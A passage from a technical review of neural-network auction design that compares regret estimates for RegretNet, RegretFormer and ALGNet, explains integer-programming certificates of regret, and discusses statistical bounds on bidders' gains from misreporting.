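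In the ALGNet auction with five bidders and ten items, the guided search found regret of 0.00525 in 1.19 hours, while the long random search took 216.9 hours to find 0.00524. With five bidders and two items, the guided search found 0.00038 in nine minutes, and the full grid took 86 hours to find 0.00039. ALGNet's own search was also accurate to within 0.00001 in all the two-item auctions, so it is inaccurate only in the larger ones.

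With $k = 0$, the guided search can miss profitable lies, as it does in the flawed auction above. No single-item lie helps in that auction, so every starting point has both reports at 0.5 or higher. Utility is flat in that region, so gradient ascent never leaves it. A random start has a 1/4 chance of falling in the free region, where it finds the lie at once. Using $k = 0$ for RegretNet is easier to accept because RegretNet's own search already uses 1,000 random starts.

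### The re-tested auctions

The table compares each network's usual search with the guided one. The percentages are RegretFormer's regret budgets.

| Auction | Bidders, items | Regret, usual search | Regret, guided search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 2, 2 | 0.00026 | 0.00026 | 0.878 |
| RegretFormer, 0.1% budget | 2, 2 | 0.00059 | 0.02165 | 0.902 |
| RegretFormer, 0.01% budget | 2, 2 | 0.00004 | 0.01831 | 0.862 |
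| RegretFormer, 0.1% budget | 2, 5 | 0.00154 | 0.04255 | 2.46 |
| RegretNet | 3, 10 | 0.00162 | 0.00162 | 5.54 |
| ALGNet | 3, 10 | 0.00156 | 0.00473 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer, 0.1% budget | 3, 10 | 0.00517 | 0.36580 | 6.18 |
| RegretNet | 5, 10 | 0.00472 | 0.00525 | 6.76 |
| ALGNet | 5, 10 | 0.00248 | 0.00519 | 6.74 |

CITransNet's estimate rose from 0.00011 to 0.00069 with two bidders and five items, and from 0.00024 to 0.00482 with three bidders and ten items.

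RegretFormer's regret of 0.366 is very large for this auction. The highest of three uniform values averages 0.75, so ten items can create at most 7.5 of value on average. Revenue is 6.18, which leaves at most 1.32 for the three bidders, or 0.44 each. A bidder who knew the other reports could add 0.366 to that by lying, an increase of more than 80%. RegretNet's regret in the same setting stayed at 0.00162 under a very different search. This is decent evidence that 0.00162 is close to the true regret, although it is still only a lower bound.

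Some of the numbers in the paper by You and colleagues conflict. The paper states that RegretNet's estimates stay nearly identical in all settings, but with five bidders and ten items the estimate rises by 11%, from 0.00472 to 0.00525. It gives the guided result for ALGNet in that setting as 0.00525 in one table and 0.00519 in another. It also describes RegretFormer's increase with ten items as "over 40 times", although its figures imply about 71. In a conference abstract in May 2026, You and colleagues corrected this to "over 70 times".

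The discrepancy in run times is larger. For ALGNet with three bidders and ten items, the search with 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps takes 47.6 hours and finds regret of 0.00478 in one table, but takes 4.26 hours and finds 0.00472 in another. The guided search took 0.27 hours and found 0.00473. If the first table is right, the guided search was about 180 times faster and found slightly less regret. If the second is right, it was about 16 times faster and found slightly more. These discrepancies don't affect the finding that the usual searches for ALGNet and RegretFormer missed most of the regret with ten items.

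It is also unclear how closely the re-tested RegretFormer matches the published one. Ivanov and colleagues reported regret of 0.00179 per bidder with three bidders and ten items, well below the 0.00517 that You and colleagues list for the usual search. The gap would nearly disappear if You and colleagues had summed regret over the three bidders instead of averaging it, but the two-bidder figures don't fit that explanation. Even if 0.366 were a total, bidders could still gain an average of 0.12 each by lying.

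### Why earlier checks missed the problem

Ivanov and colleagues worried that RegretFormer might earn more only because the search for profitable lies worked less well on it, so they tested this in two ways. First, they took lies that worked on RegretNet and on EquivariantNet, an earlier network that also ignores the order of bidders and items, and tried them on RegretFormer. With three bidders and ten items, these lies gained 0.00178, compared with 0.00222 for lies found by searching RegretFormer directly. Second, they trained a RegretNet to imitate RegretFormer's outcomes, searched the imitation for lies and tried those on RegretFormer. These lies gained 0.00258, compared with 0.00238 from searching RegretFormer directly. Ivanov and colleagues concluded that the search was not underestimating RegretFormer's regret.

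Testing one network with misreports found for another can reveal profitable misreports that the first network's own search missed. When Ivanov and colleagues trained each network on a mix of auction sizes, this check showed that EquivariantNet's regret was higher than its own search suggested. But all the misreports in these checks came from gradient searches with a step size of 0.1, so the checks could miss whatever that step size misses. RegretFormer's training used the same step size. Training does not penalize profitable misreports that such steps cannot reach, so the network can raise revenue in ways that create them.

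This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because RegretNet also trains with steps of 0.1 and shows no such gap. RegretFormer differs from RegretNet in its attention layers and its budget-based loss, but You et al. did not test these changes separately, so their results don't show which one is responsible. The developers of the re-tested networks do not appear to have published replies.

RegretFormer's revenue is evidence, independent of any search, that it is not strategy-proof. With two bidders and two items, it earned 0.902 in the re-test and 0.908 in its original paper, both above the limit of 0.892 that Jiang and colleagues proved for strategy-proof auctions. The margin is small, but the result agrees with the guided search. Jiang and colleagues attribute the 0.908 to RegretNet, but they may have mislabeled it, because it equals RegretFormer's published revenue and is higher than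 both the 0.878 that Dütting and colleagues reported for RegretNet and the 0.889 that Ivanov and colleagues got for it. The revenue bound cannot replace a search, because an auction can earn less than the bound without being strategy-proof. With the tighter budget, RegretFormer earned only 0.862, and the guided search still found regret of 0.018.

### What happens to the revenue rankings

Ivanov and colleagues ranked the networks by revenue at equal regret budgets. With three bidders, ten items and a budget of 0.1%, RegretFormer earned 6.121, EquivariantNet 5.744 and RegretNet 5.590. This ranking is only meaningful if the three auctions have similar true regret. The results from You and colleagues mean we can't assume this for RegretFormer, and nobody has re-tested the versions of EquivariantNet and RegretNet that Ivanov and colleagues trained with the budget-based loss.

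Rahme and colleagues proposed the score $(\sqrt P - \sqrt R)^2$, where $P$ is revenue and $R$ is total regret over all bidders. It gives a rough idea of how much the correction matters. The table shows this score for the re-tested auctions with three bidders and ten items.

| Auction | Revenue | Score, usual search | Score, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretFormer | 6.18 | 5.58 | 2.07 |
| ALGNet | 5.55 | 5.23 | 5.00 |
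| RegretNet | 5.54 | 5.22 | 5.22 |
| Separate Myerson auctions | 5.31 | 5.31 | 5.31 |

With several bidders, the formula's guarantee is only conjectured, so the score can rank auctions but does not predict the seller's revenue. The order still changes completely. RegretFormer drops from first place to last, and would be last even if its regret figure were already a total. ALGNet falls behind RegretNet here, although the two remain nearly tied with five bidders. ALGNet's main advantage, easier training, does not depend on these figures.

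The separate Myerson auctions, which are exactly strategy-proof and require no training, have the best score after the correction. Ivanov and colleagues had warned that classic auctions might earn more where any violation of strategy-proofness is highly undesirable. They were referring to RegretFormer's small reported regret, before anyone had found the much larger violations.

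## Proving a bound on regret with integer programming

A search for profitable misreports can miss the best one, so Curry and colleagues replaced it with an optimization problem that a solver can finish. Once the solver finishes, no report in the permitted range earns the bidder more than the best one it found. Their paper gave the first certified regret figures for learned auctions. The method works only if every step of the network can be written as a certain kind of equation. RegretNet's steps can't, so much of the work went into changing the network.

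### The best lie as an optimization problem

Take a trained network, one valuation profile $v$ and one bidder $i$. The network's weights and the rivals' reports are now constants. The unknowns are the bidder's own reports and everything the network computes from them, including her probability $z_{ij}$ of winning each item and her payment $p_i$. Her best lie solves

$$\max_{b_i \in [0,1]^m} \; \sum_j z_{ij} v_{ij} - p_i,$$

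subject to $z$ and $p$ being the network's outputs for the reports $(b_i, v_{-i})$. Subtracting her utility from honesty, which takes one run of the auction to compute, gives her regret.

Most of the network consists of weighted sums, which are linear equations. The exceptions inside the network are its *ReLU units*, which turn a weighted sum $h$ into $x = \max(0, h)$. A ReLU has two linear pieces, and a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1 can select between them. If $h$ always lies between a negative number $L$ and a positive number $U$, four inequalities are enough:

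$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge h, \qquad x \le U\delta, \qquad x \le h - L(1-\delta).$$

Setting $\delta = 1$ forces $x = h$, and setting $\delta = 0$ forces $x = 0$. The result is a *mixed-integer linear program*, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers handle such programs routinely.

An auction with one ReLU unit illustrates the encoding. A single bidder reports $b$ for a single item, and the unit computes $h = 2b - 1$. She wins with probability $x = \max(0, 2b-1)$ and pays $0.5x$, so reporting her true value never gives her negative utility. If her value is 0.8, reporting it truthfully gives her $x = 0.6$ and a utility of $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$. The bounds on $h$ are $L = -1$ and $U = 1$, so the constraints are $x \ge 0$, $x \ge 2b-1$, $x \le \delta$ and $x \le 2b - \delta$.

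- With $\delta = 0$, $x$ is 0, $b$ is at most 0.5, and her utility is 0.
- With $\delta = 1$, $x$ is $2b-1$, $b$ is at least 0.5, and her utility is $0.3(2b-1)$, which peaks at 0.3 when she reports 1.

Her regret is therefore $0.3 - 0.18 = 0.12$. This is a proof, because the two cases cover every possible report.

A network with 128 such units has up to $2^{128}$ cases, far too many to check one by one, so solvers use *branch and bound*. They first let the $\delta$ variables take fractional values, which gives an easy linear program whose optimum is at least as high as the true one. If this optimum for a group of cases is below the utility of a lie already found, the solver discards the whole group. Otherwise it splits the group by fixing one more $\delta$ at 0 or 1, and repeats. Throughout the run, the solver tracks the utility of the best lie found so far and an upper bound on the utility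 of any lie. The two are equal when the run finishes. Stopping early still gives a valid but looser upper bound on regret.

### Softmax, payments and stable units

RegretNet's softmax is a smooth curve, so no finite set of linear pieces represents it exactly. Curry and colleagues replaced it with *sparsemax*, which picks the list of probabilities closest to the scores in ordinary distance. It subtracts one number $\tau$ from every score and cuts off at zero, with $\tau$ chosen so that the results sum to one. For scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, $\tau$ is 0.1 and the probabilities are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, where softmax would give 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. For each score $s_j$, the program contains the constraints

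$$z_j - s_j + \tau = \mu_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0, \qquad \mu_j \ge 0, \qquad z_j \mu_j = 0,$$

together with $\sum_j z_j = 1$. The last constraint in the row allows at most one of $z_j$ and $\mu_j$ to be non-zero, and the solver can branch on that choice just as it branches on $\delta$. A piecewise linear curve also replaces the sigmoid function that produces the payment fraction.

The payment is harder to encode than the bidder's value for her allocation. That value, $\sum_j z_{ij} v_{ij}$, is linear because her true values $v_{ij}$ are constants. But RegretNet charges her $p_i = \tilde p_i \sum_j z_{ij} b_{ij}$, where the fraction $\tilde p_i$, the probabilities $z_{ij}$ and the reports $b_{ij}$ are all unknown. Curry and colleagues tried two ways to handle this product. One keeps the payment rule and splits it into $y_i = \sum_j z_{ij} b_{ij}$ and $p_i = \tilde p_i y_i$. Each equation then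 multiplies unknowns only in pairs, and the Gurobi solver can still find the global optimum, though usually more slowly than if the payment were linear.

The other way is to have the network output the payment directly. This removes the product, but it also removes the guarantee that an honest bidder never overpays, so training must penalize overcharging instead. The penalty made training unstable, so Curry and colleagues first trained a network with the original payment rule, then trained a second network, which outputs payments directly, to imitate it. This technique is called *distillation*. The second network overcharged honest bidders at about 5% of profiles, by at most 0.008. Correcting for those profiles lowered revenue by less than 1%.

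Solving also gets faster if fewer units need a $\delta$. When $L$ and $U$ have the same sign, a unit is always on or always off, so a single linear equation describes it. For each unit, Curry and colleagues added the term $-\tanh(1 + LU)$ to the training loss. The term falls as $LU$ rises, so training pushes the two bounds towards the same sign.

### The first certificates

Curry and colleagues certified 1,000 random profiles for each network in the table. Values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the two-bidder rows give the first bidder's regret.

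| Bidders, items | Payment | Regularizer | Seconds per profile | Revenue | Estimated regret | Certified regret | Estimated as share of certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | product | no | 25.6 | 0.593 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 73% |
| 1, 2 | product | yes | 7.2 | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 70% |
| 1, 2 | direct | yes | 0.03 | 0.568 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 84% |
| 2, 2 | product | no | 13.9 | 0.876 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 64% |
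| 2, 2 | product | yes | 5.8 | 0.874 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 63% |
| 2, 2 | direct | yes | 5.5 | 0.882 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 53% |

The gradient search missed between 16% and 47% of the regret. The two averages come from different profiles, 3,000 for the search and 1,000 for the solver, but the reported spread is too small for sampling error to explain the gap. A reviewer of the paper by Curry and colleagues found the result reassuring because the older estimates, though too low, were within a factor of two.

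That factor doesn't apply to other auctions. The search took 1,000 gradient steps from the honest profile, while RegretNet's own test restarts from 1,000 random points. Sparsemax may also have made the search harder because it can set a probability to exactly 0 or 1, where a small change in the report has no effect and the gradient is zero. You et al. later found RegretNet's own search accurate in a two-item auction, which suggests that the shortfall depends on the network and the search settings.

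Most profiles have little regret, but the averages also hide a few with regret near 0.1, especially with two bidders. In the one-bidder network with the regularizer, the highest regret at any certified profile was only 0.014, but the best lie was often far from the honest report.

Solve times depend much more on the number of items than on the number of bidders, because an extra item adds a dimension to the space of lies, while an extra bidder adds only constants. In a further test on 250 profiles, with direct payments, the mean time was 5 seconds for three bidders and two items, 72 seconds for three bidders and three items, and 161 seconds for two bidders and three items. Curry and colleagues could not fully explain why, with three items, two bidders took longer than three, but they suggested that the difference came from the networks themselves.

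At 161 seconds each, 1,000 profiles take about 45 hours per bidder. Certificates were therefore available for small auctions but not for ten-item auctions, where they would have been most useful.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate proves that, for a given network and valuation profile, a particular bidder cannot gain more than a stated amount by misreporting within the permitted range while her rivals report honestly. It does not cover a profile in which one value differs by 0.01. A reviewer objected that Curry and colleagues wrote too loosely of certifying "strategyproofness", when they had certified how much bidders can gain at particular profiles. The regret at each profile is exact up to the solver's tolerance, so the average of 1,000 certificates has no search error, but it still has sampling error because the profiles are a sample.

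To cover all profiles, the program would have to choose the true values as well as the lie:

$$\max_{v,\, b_i} \; \Big[\sum_j z_{ij}(b_i, v_{-i})\, v_{ij} - p_i(b_i, v_{-i})\Big] - \Big[\sum_j z_{ij}(v)\, v_{ij} - p_i(v)\Big].$$

The bidder's value for the allocation now multiplies two unknowns, $z_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$, so the program again contains products of unknowns, even for a network with direct payments. The program also needs two copies of the network, one for the lie and one for the honest report, which doubles the number of $\delta$ variables. The number of unknown inputs rises from two to six with two bidders and two items, and from 10 to 40 with three bidders and ten items.

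One alternative is to certify regret at a grid of profiles and bound how much it can change between them. A grid with spacing 0.1 puts every profile within 0.05 of a certified one. If regret changes at most twice as fast as the values do, regret at any profile is at most the largest certified regret plus 0.1. For two bidders and two items, this takes 10,000 certificates, or about 16 hours per bidder at 5.8 seconds each. But a margin of 0.1 is ten times the average regret in these networks. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 100 million certificates, or about 18 years per bidder on the same machine.

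### All profiles at once, for a single item

With only one item, we can avoid the products. A deterministic single-item auction is strategy-proof if its allocation is *monotone* (a winner who raises her bid still wins) and the winner pays the lowest bid with which she would have won. The argument is the same as for the second-price auction. Checking the allocation is enough, because it determines the correct payments.

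*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, October 2026) used this fact to verify learned auctions over every possible bid profile. The auctions are for *correlated* bidders, where one bidder's value carries information about another's. Myerson's solution assumes independent values. Its natural extension gives the item to the bidder with the highest *marginal profit*, a version of the virtual value that is never negative. Under correlation, this rule is usually not monotone, because a bidder who raises her bid also changes the estimate of her rival's marginal profit, which may then exceed her own. With three or more bidders, finding the best monotone rule is NP-hard even to approximate.

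Guo and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to imitate the marginal-profit rule and then checked the imitation. For each bidder $i$ and each other outcome $j$ (a rival wins, or nobody does), an integer program looks for the largest violation:

$$\max \; b_i' - b_i \quad \text{subject to } i \text{ winning at } (b_i, b_{-i}) \text{ and } j \text{ at } (b_i', b_{-i}).$$

All the rivals' bids are unknowns here too. If the program finds that a bidder wins by bidding 0.6 and loses by bidding 0.7, then a bidder with value 0.7 can bid 0.6, pay at most 0.6 and gain at least 0.1. If all the programs return zero or have no solution, the auction is strategy-proof. With $n$ bidders there are $n^2$ programs, and none contains a payment or a true value.

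Verification reportedly took 21 to 100 minutes per auction for ten auctions with five bidders and one item, and all ten passed. Each auction needs 25 programs, so one program takes between 50 seconds and 4 minutes on average. The networks are a variant of RegretNet whose allocation part has two layers of 50 units. Guo and colleagues use the payment network only to help with training, then discard it and compute payments from the allocation. The guarantee holds for any distribution of values, and the distribution affects only the revenue.

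The main method uses even smaller networks, with two layers of 20 units. Small networks can't reproduce the fine detail of the marginal-profit rule, where most of the violations occur, so their imitation is often monotone even though the rule is not. With two bidders, one training run was enough for all but two distributions. With three to five bidders, at least six runs in ten passed.

The two exceptions, distributions that Guo and colleagues had built to mislead the method, needed more work. A failed check returns specific violations, which further training can penalize. If some remain, a second integer program runs after the bids arrive, so the auction depends on a solver every time it runs. This program finds the highest bid at which the apparent winner would still lose and raises her price to at least that level, leaving the item unsold if she bid less. On the harder of the two distributions,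 this raised the best revenue from 0.452 to 0.463, against 0.381 for a second-price auction with the best minimum price.

This shortcut fails when there are several items. An and Du list cyclic monotonicity, the multi-item counterpart of monotonicity, among the conditions that could replace a regret penalty. But this condition multiplies differences in values by differences in allocation, which reintroduces the products of unknowns.

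### Faster verifiers

Curry and colleagues called their solution method "relatively naive" and expected better branching rules to speed it up. Tools built specifically for neural networks have since improved greatly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best ones now combine branch and bound with fast calculation of bounds on graphics processors. One long-standing test has 186 problems about aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 units. These originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each.

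Other results are closer to what auctions need. One set of problems, with two to six inputs, tests whether a controller meets a safety condition at every state in a range. The winning tool proved six of the 12 cases and refuted the other six. An all-profiles check with two bidders and two items also has six inputs, though it adds products that those problems lack. Products do occur in a set that tests how badly a network's proposed schedule for a power grid can violate physical limits. The winner solved 63 of its 69 cases, but only for small changes around a known load. It also solved 62.5% of the cases on small image classifiers that use softmax, again for tiny changes to the input. Softmax is therefore no longer a strict obstacle, although proofs for tiny input changes are much easier than a proof for every report a bidder could make.

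Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition included 50 problems with planted counterexamples that gradient searches struggle to find. The winner found all 50, but two other tools wrongly reported that 12 and 18 of the properties were proven. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another because of rounding. Rounding hardly matters for a certified regret of 0.01, because the network and its encoding agreed to about one part in a million in the auctions of Curry and colleagues. A bug that makes the solver discard the wrong group of cases matters much more, since the solver could miss a large violation and still report a low bound. The competition's organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

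### The cost of a verifiable network

With two bidders and two items, the networks that Curry and colleagues could certify earned 0.874 to 0.882, about the same as RegretNet's 0.878. But their estimated regret was 0.006 to 0.011, compared with less than 0.001 for RegretNet, so bidders had more to gain by lying. One reviewer blamed sparsemax, and another wanted a separate test of each change. Curry and colleagues did not know whether the architecture or the tuning was responsible. They argued that their network can represent the same class of functions as RegretNet. If so, better training might close the gap.

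The regularizer seems to reduce revenue only slightly. In the two-bidder auction with the product rule, it changed revenue from 0.876 to 0.874 and certified regret from 0.014 to 0.013. With one bidder, revenue dropped from 0.593 to 0.569 but stayed above the strategy-proof optimum of 0.549, and certified regret fell from 0.019 to 0.004.

The single-item results of Guo and colleagues allow a comparison after full verification. The table shows how far revenue falls, on average, below that of the marginal-profit rule, an upper bound that no strategy-proof auction is likely to reach.

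| Bidders | Small imitation network | Verified RegretNet variant | Second-price auction with best minimum price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 0.78% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

With four or five bidders, the verified RegretNet variant earns less than a classic auction that needs no training. Guo and colleagues did little tuning of this variant and suspect that it needs longer training, so the comparison may understate what it can earn. The imitation networks show that a small, verifiable network can come very close to the upper bound. However, they had a good rule to imitate, and theory provides such a rule only for auctions of a single item.

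A certificate also applies only to the network that the solver analysed. When Curry and colleagues distilled one network into another, they certified the second network but proved nothing about the original. A seller with an auction already in use would have to replace it to get a proof. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) avoids this by auditing a trained auction without replacing or retraining it. The audit alters the auction's internal features and measures how allocations, payments and incentives respond. It gives no upper bound on regret, and the paper presents it as a complement to formal certification.

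## What sampled data can prove about incentives

A certificate covers one valuation profile, but other profiles that nobody certified will arise when the auction is used. An evaluator has to generalize to those from a sample. Statistical inequalities make this possible by bounding expected regret by the average regret on the sampled profiles plus a margin for sampling error. The margin depends mainly on whether the designer also used the sample to choose the auction.

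### A bound for every network at once

Training selects weights that do well on the training profiles, so regret on those profiles tends to be lower than on new ones. Dütting and colleagues allow for this with a bound that holds simultaneously for all auctions in a class, and therefore for whichever one training selects. Let $R$ be expected regret averaged over the $n$ bidders, and let $\bar R_L$ be the same quantity averaged over $L$ training profiles. If no bundle is worth more than 1 to any bidder and honest bidders never lose by taking part, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

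$$R \le \bar R_L + 2\Delta_L + C'\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{L}}.$$

The last term is a confidence term, which covers the chance of an unrepresentative sample, and $C'$ is an unspecified constant. The capacity term $\Delta_L$ grows with the variety of auctions in the class:

$$\Delta_L = \inf_{r > 0}\left(\frac{r}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{8\log \mathcal N(r/2)}{L}}\right).$$

Here $\mathcal N(r)$ is a *covering number*, the smallest number of reference auctions such that every auction in the class lies within $r$ of one of them. The distance between two auctions is the total difference in their allocation probabilities and payments at the profile where that total is largest.

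The proof approximates an infinite class of auctions with a finite list of reference auctions. If two auctions are within 0.01 of each other, a bidder's utility differs by at most 0.01 between them. Regret is the bidder's utility from the best misreport minus the utility from reporting truthfully, so it differs by at most 0.02. The reference auctions therefore give a finite list of reference regret functions, and a standard result from learning theory bounds how far the sample average can be from the true average for all of them. The proof assumes the exact maximum over misreports is given and does not address how to compute it.

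For networks with $H$ hidden layers of $K$ units, $d$ parameters in total and a limit $W$ on the size of the weights, Dütting and colleagues prove that $\Delta_L$ is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{H d \log(L W \max\{K, mn\})}{L}}.$$

In the experiments with one bidder and two items, the allocation and payment networks each had two hidden layers of 100 units, for a total of about 21,300 parameters. The training sample had 640,000 profiles. With $W$ and the constant both set to 1, $\Delta_L$ is about 1.09, so the bound on expected regret is at least 2.2. But regret cannot exceed 1 on this scale, because a bidder earns at most 1 by lying and at least 0 by being honest, so the bound holds for any auction, trained or not.

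Setting the constants to 1 is generous, since the definition of $\Delta_L$ already contains a factor of $\sqrt 8$. The confidence term is only 0.002 at 95% confidence with $C' = 1$, but on the same assumptions it would take about 3.3 million profiles to bring $2\Delta_L$ below 1, and about six trillion to bring it down to 0.001.

The theorem proves that the margin shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so low regret on the training profiles is a sound target given enough data. It gives no reason to think that 640,000 profiles are enough. The evidence that they are comes from the test on 10,000 new profiles, which needs a different bound.

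### Fresh profiles for a fixed auction

If the test profiles played no part in choosing the auction, the capacity term disappears. Ravindranath, Jiang and Parkes (2026), in *Data Market Design through Deep Learning*, state the resulting bound for mechanisms that sell information about an unknown state of the world. Their buyers can lie about their values and can also disobey the action that the seller recommends, and regret covers both deviations together. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

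$$R \le \bar R_L + c\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2L}},$$

where $c$ is an upper limit on regret at any profile. This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the average of independent quantities with a known range.

Ravindranath and colleagues illustrate it for two buyers with values uniform between 0 and 1, using the stricter standard that honesty must be best at every profile. They assume $2^{20}$ test profiles, about a million, and 95% confidence. The range depends on a parameter $\alpha$, which measures how much a buyer loses when her rival also acts correctly on the information.

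| Competition between buyers | Range $c$ | Margin | Upper bound if sample regret is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 6 | 0.0072 | 0.0082 |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 12 | 0.0143 | 0.0153 |

(The paper prints the last figure as 0.0154.) When the two states of the world were equally likely, the learned mechanisms earned 0.279 and 0.553 in these settings, so each bound is about 3% of revenue. The class-wide bound in the same paper is much weaker. For $\alpha = 0.5$ and the same number of profiles, its confidence term would be 0.075, before adding anything for capacity.

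The auction tests used far fewer profiles. Dütting and colleagues tested 10,000. With two items worth up to 1 each, regret can be as high as 2, so that sample gives a margin of 0.024, more than twenty times the regret they reported. With ten items, the margin is 0.12. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so making it ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many profiles, each with its own search for misreports.

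Much of this margin comes from the choice of inequality. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of regret, so it gives the same margin for an auction with tiny regret almost everywhere as for one whose regret swings between the extremes. An empirical Bernstein bound also uses the observed variance. If the regrets in the data-market illustration had a standard deviation of 0.01, this bound would lower the figure of 0.0082 to about 0.0011.

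Neither inequality applies if the evaluator uses the test sample to pick the auction, for example by training five networks and reporting the one with the lowest test regret. In that example, requiring 99% confidence for each network gives 95% confidence for whichever one she reports, and widens Hoeffding's margin by only 24%. The bounds also no longer apply if the bidders' values follow a different distribution once the auction is in use.

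### Exact regret is not what a search supplies

Both the class-wide and the fixed-mechanism bound start from $\bar R_L$, the exact regret on the sample. A search gives only a lower bound on it, and adding a margin to a lower bound doesn't guarantee an upper bound. Ravindranath and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees leave out any error in the search for the best deviation, and they call their reported regrets diagnostics. The figures of 0.0082 and 0.0153 are therefore conditional on a sample regret that nobody computed exactly. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026), a paper on participants who act through proxies, attributes the underestimation to the search at each profile, "which no concentration bound repairs".

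A search for profitable misreports can greatly underestimate regret, as a flawed second-price auction shows. Two bidders have values uniform between 0 and 1, and one of them gets the item free whenever her report falls in a particular window one millionth wide. Her best report is always inside the window, whatever her value, and her expected regret from reporting truthfully is 1/3. Suppose an evaluator tries 1,000 random misreports at each of 10,000 profiles. Refining the misreports with gradient steps doesn't help, because her utility is flat in her report except where it jumps. The search hits the window at about ten profiles, so the estimated average regret is about 0.0003. Adding Hoeffding's margin of 0.012 gives an apparent upper bound of 0.0125, far below the true value of 1/3.

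Sampling more profiles makes this worse, because the estimate stays near 0.0003 while the margin around it shrinks. An evaluator who checked the ten profiles individually and tried the same lie on the others would find the whole problem immediately.

Certified regret can replace $\bar R_L$ because it is never below the exact regret. Curry and colleagues certified a two-bidder network whose first bidder had an average certified regret of 0.013 over 1,000 random profiles. With two items, Hoeffding's margin is 0.077, so that bidder's expected regret is at most 0.09 with 95% confidence. The bound is loose, but it doesn't depend on how well a search performed.

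### From the average to the tail

Even an exact value for expected regret $R$ does not show how regret is distributed over profiles. If regret is at least $x$ at a share $q$ of profiles, those profiles contribute at least $qx$ to the average, so $q \le R/x$. This is Markov's inequality, which Dütting and colleagues use to turn expected regret into a statement about quantiles. For example, an expected regret of 0.001 allows regret of at least 0.05 at up to 2% of profiles. The average alone cannot support a stronger claim, because an auction with regret of 0.05 at 2% of profiles and none elsewhere has exactly this expected regret.

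The limits weaken quickly when all the evaluator has is an upper confidence bound on the average.

| A bidder's expected regret is at most | Regret above 0.01 | Regret above 0.05 | Regret above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | up to 10% of profiles | up to 2% | up to 0.2% |
| 0.0082 | up to 82% | up to 16% | up to 1.6% |
| 0.0153 | no limit | up to 31% | up to 3.1% |

The data-market bounds apply to regret averaged over two buyers. If one buyer has all the regret, the bound on her regret is twice as high.

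Counting the sampled profiles with high regret gives a much tighter bound on their share than using the average. If a share $q$ of all profiles has regret above 0.05, a sample of $L$ profiles contains none of them with probability $(1-q)^L$. So if exact regret stays below 0.05 at all of 10,000 sampled profiles, the share above it is less than 0.03% with 95% confidence, compared with the 2% that Markov's inequality allows. The count has to use exact or certified regret, for the same reason as before. In one of the one-bidder networks of Curry and colleagues, the highest certified regret at 1,000 profiles was 0.014, which supports the claim that at most 0.3% of profiles exceed that level. Readers can't make this calculation from a published average.

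### The best lie for a bidder who knows only her own value

Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, estimate what a bidder can gain by lying when, unlike in the definition of regret, she doesn't know the other reports. They had in mind auctions that are already in use and known not to be incentive compatible, such as the first-price auctions that display-advertising exchanges were then adopting. Let $U_i(r; v)$ again be bidder $i$'s utility at profile $v$ if she reports $r$ and the others report honestly. Their measure for her is

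$$\gamma_i = \max_{v_i,\, r} \; \mathbf E_{v_{-i}}\big[U_i(r; v) - U_i(v_i; v)\big].$$

This averages the gain from each misreport and then takes the maximum, whereas expected regret takes the maximum gain for each set of valuations and then averages. Suppose a bidder in a first-price auction values the item at 0.8, and her rival truthfully bids 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability.

| Her bid | Gain if rival bids 0.2 | Gain if rival bids 0.6 | Average |
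|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Just above 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chosen after seeing the rival's bid | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Bidding truthfully gives her zero utility here, so the entries are also her utilities. On average, she can gain at most 0.3 if she must commit to one bid and at most 0.4 if she sees the rival's bid first.

Expected regret also averages over the bidder's own value, while $\gamma_i$ takes the value at which she gains most from lying. Suppose she values the item at 0.8 only one time in ten and at 0.1 otherwise, when no winning bid is worth making. Her expected regret drops to 0.04, but $\gamma_i$ is still 0.3. In the half-price auction described earlier, expected regret is 1/8, but $\gamma_i$ is zero because the auction is Bayesian incentive compatible. Neither measure therefore bounds the other. A seller who cares about a particular group of bidders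 may learn more from $\gamma_i$.

### Estimating the gain on a grid

To estimate $\gamma_i$, Balcan and colleagues draw $N$ profiles and lay a grid over the possible values. For every pair of a true value and a report on the grid, they average the gain from that report over the sampled rivals, and they keep the largest average. The best lie may fall between grid points, but they prove that the estimate is still close to the true $\gamma_i$, so the guarantee accounts for the search error.

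A bidder's utility in an auction can jump. In a first-price auction, a bidder who raises her report from just below the highest rival bid to just above it goes from losing to winning. Each sampled profile produces one such jump, and a grid of reports could miss a profitable misreport if many of the jumps fell between the same two neighboring grid points. Balcan and colleagues rule this out with a condition called *dispersion*. A set of functions is $(w,k)$-dispersed if no ball of radius $w$ contains the jumps of more than $k$ of them. Moving a report by at most $w$ then makes at most $k$ of the $N$ sampled utilities jump, and the rest change gradually.

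For single-item first-price auctions, they prove that the error is at most

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{n + \kappa^{-1}}{\sqrt N}\right),$$

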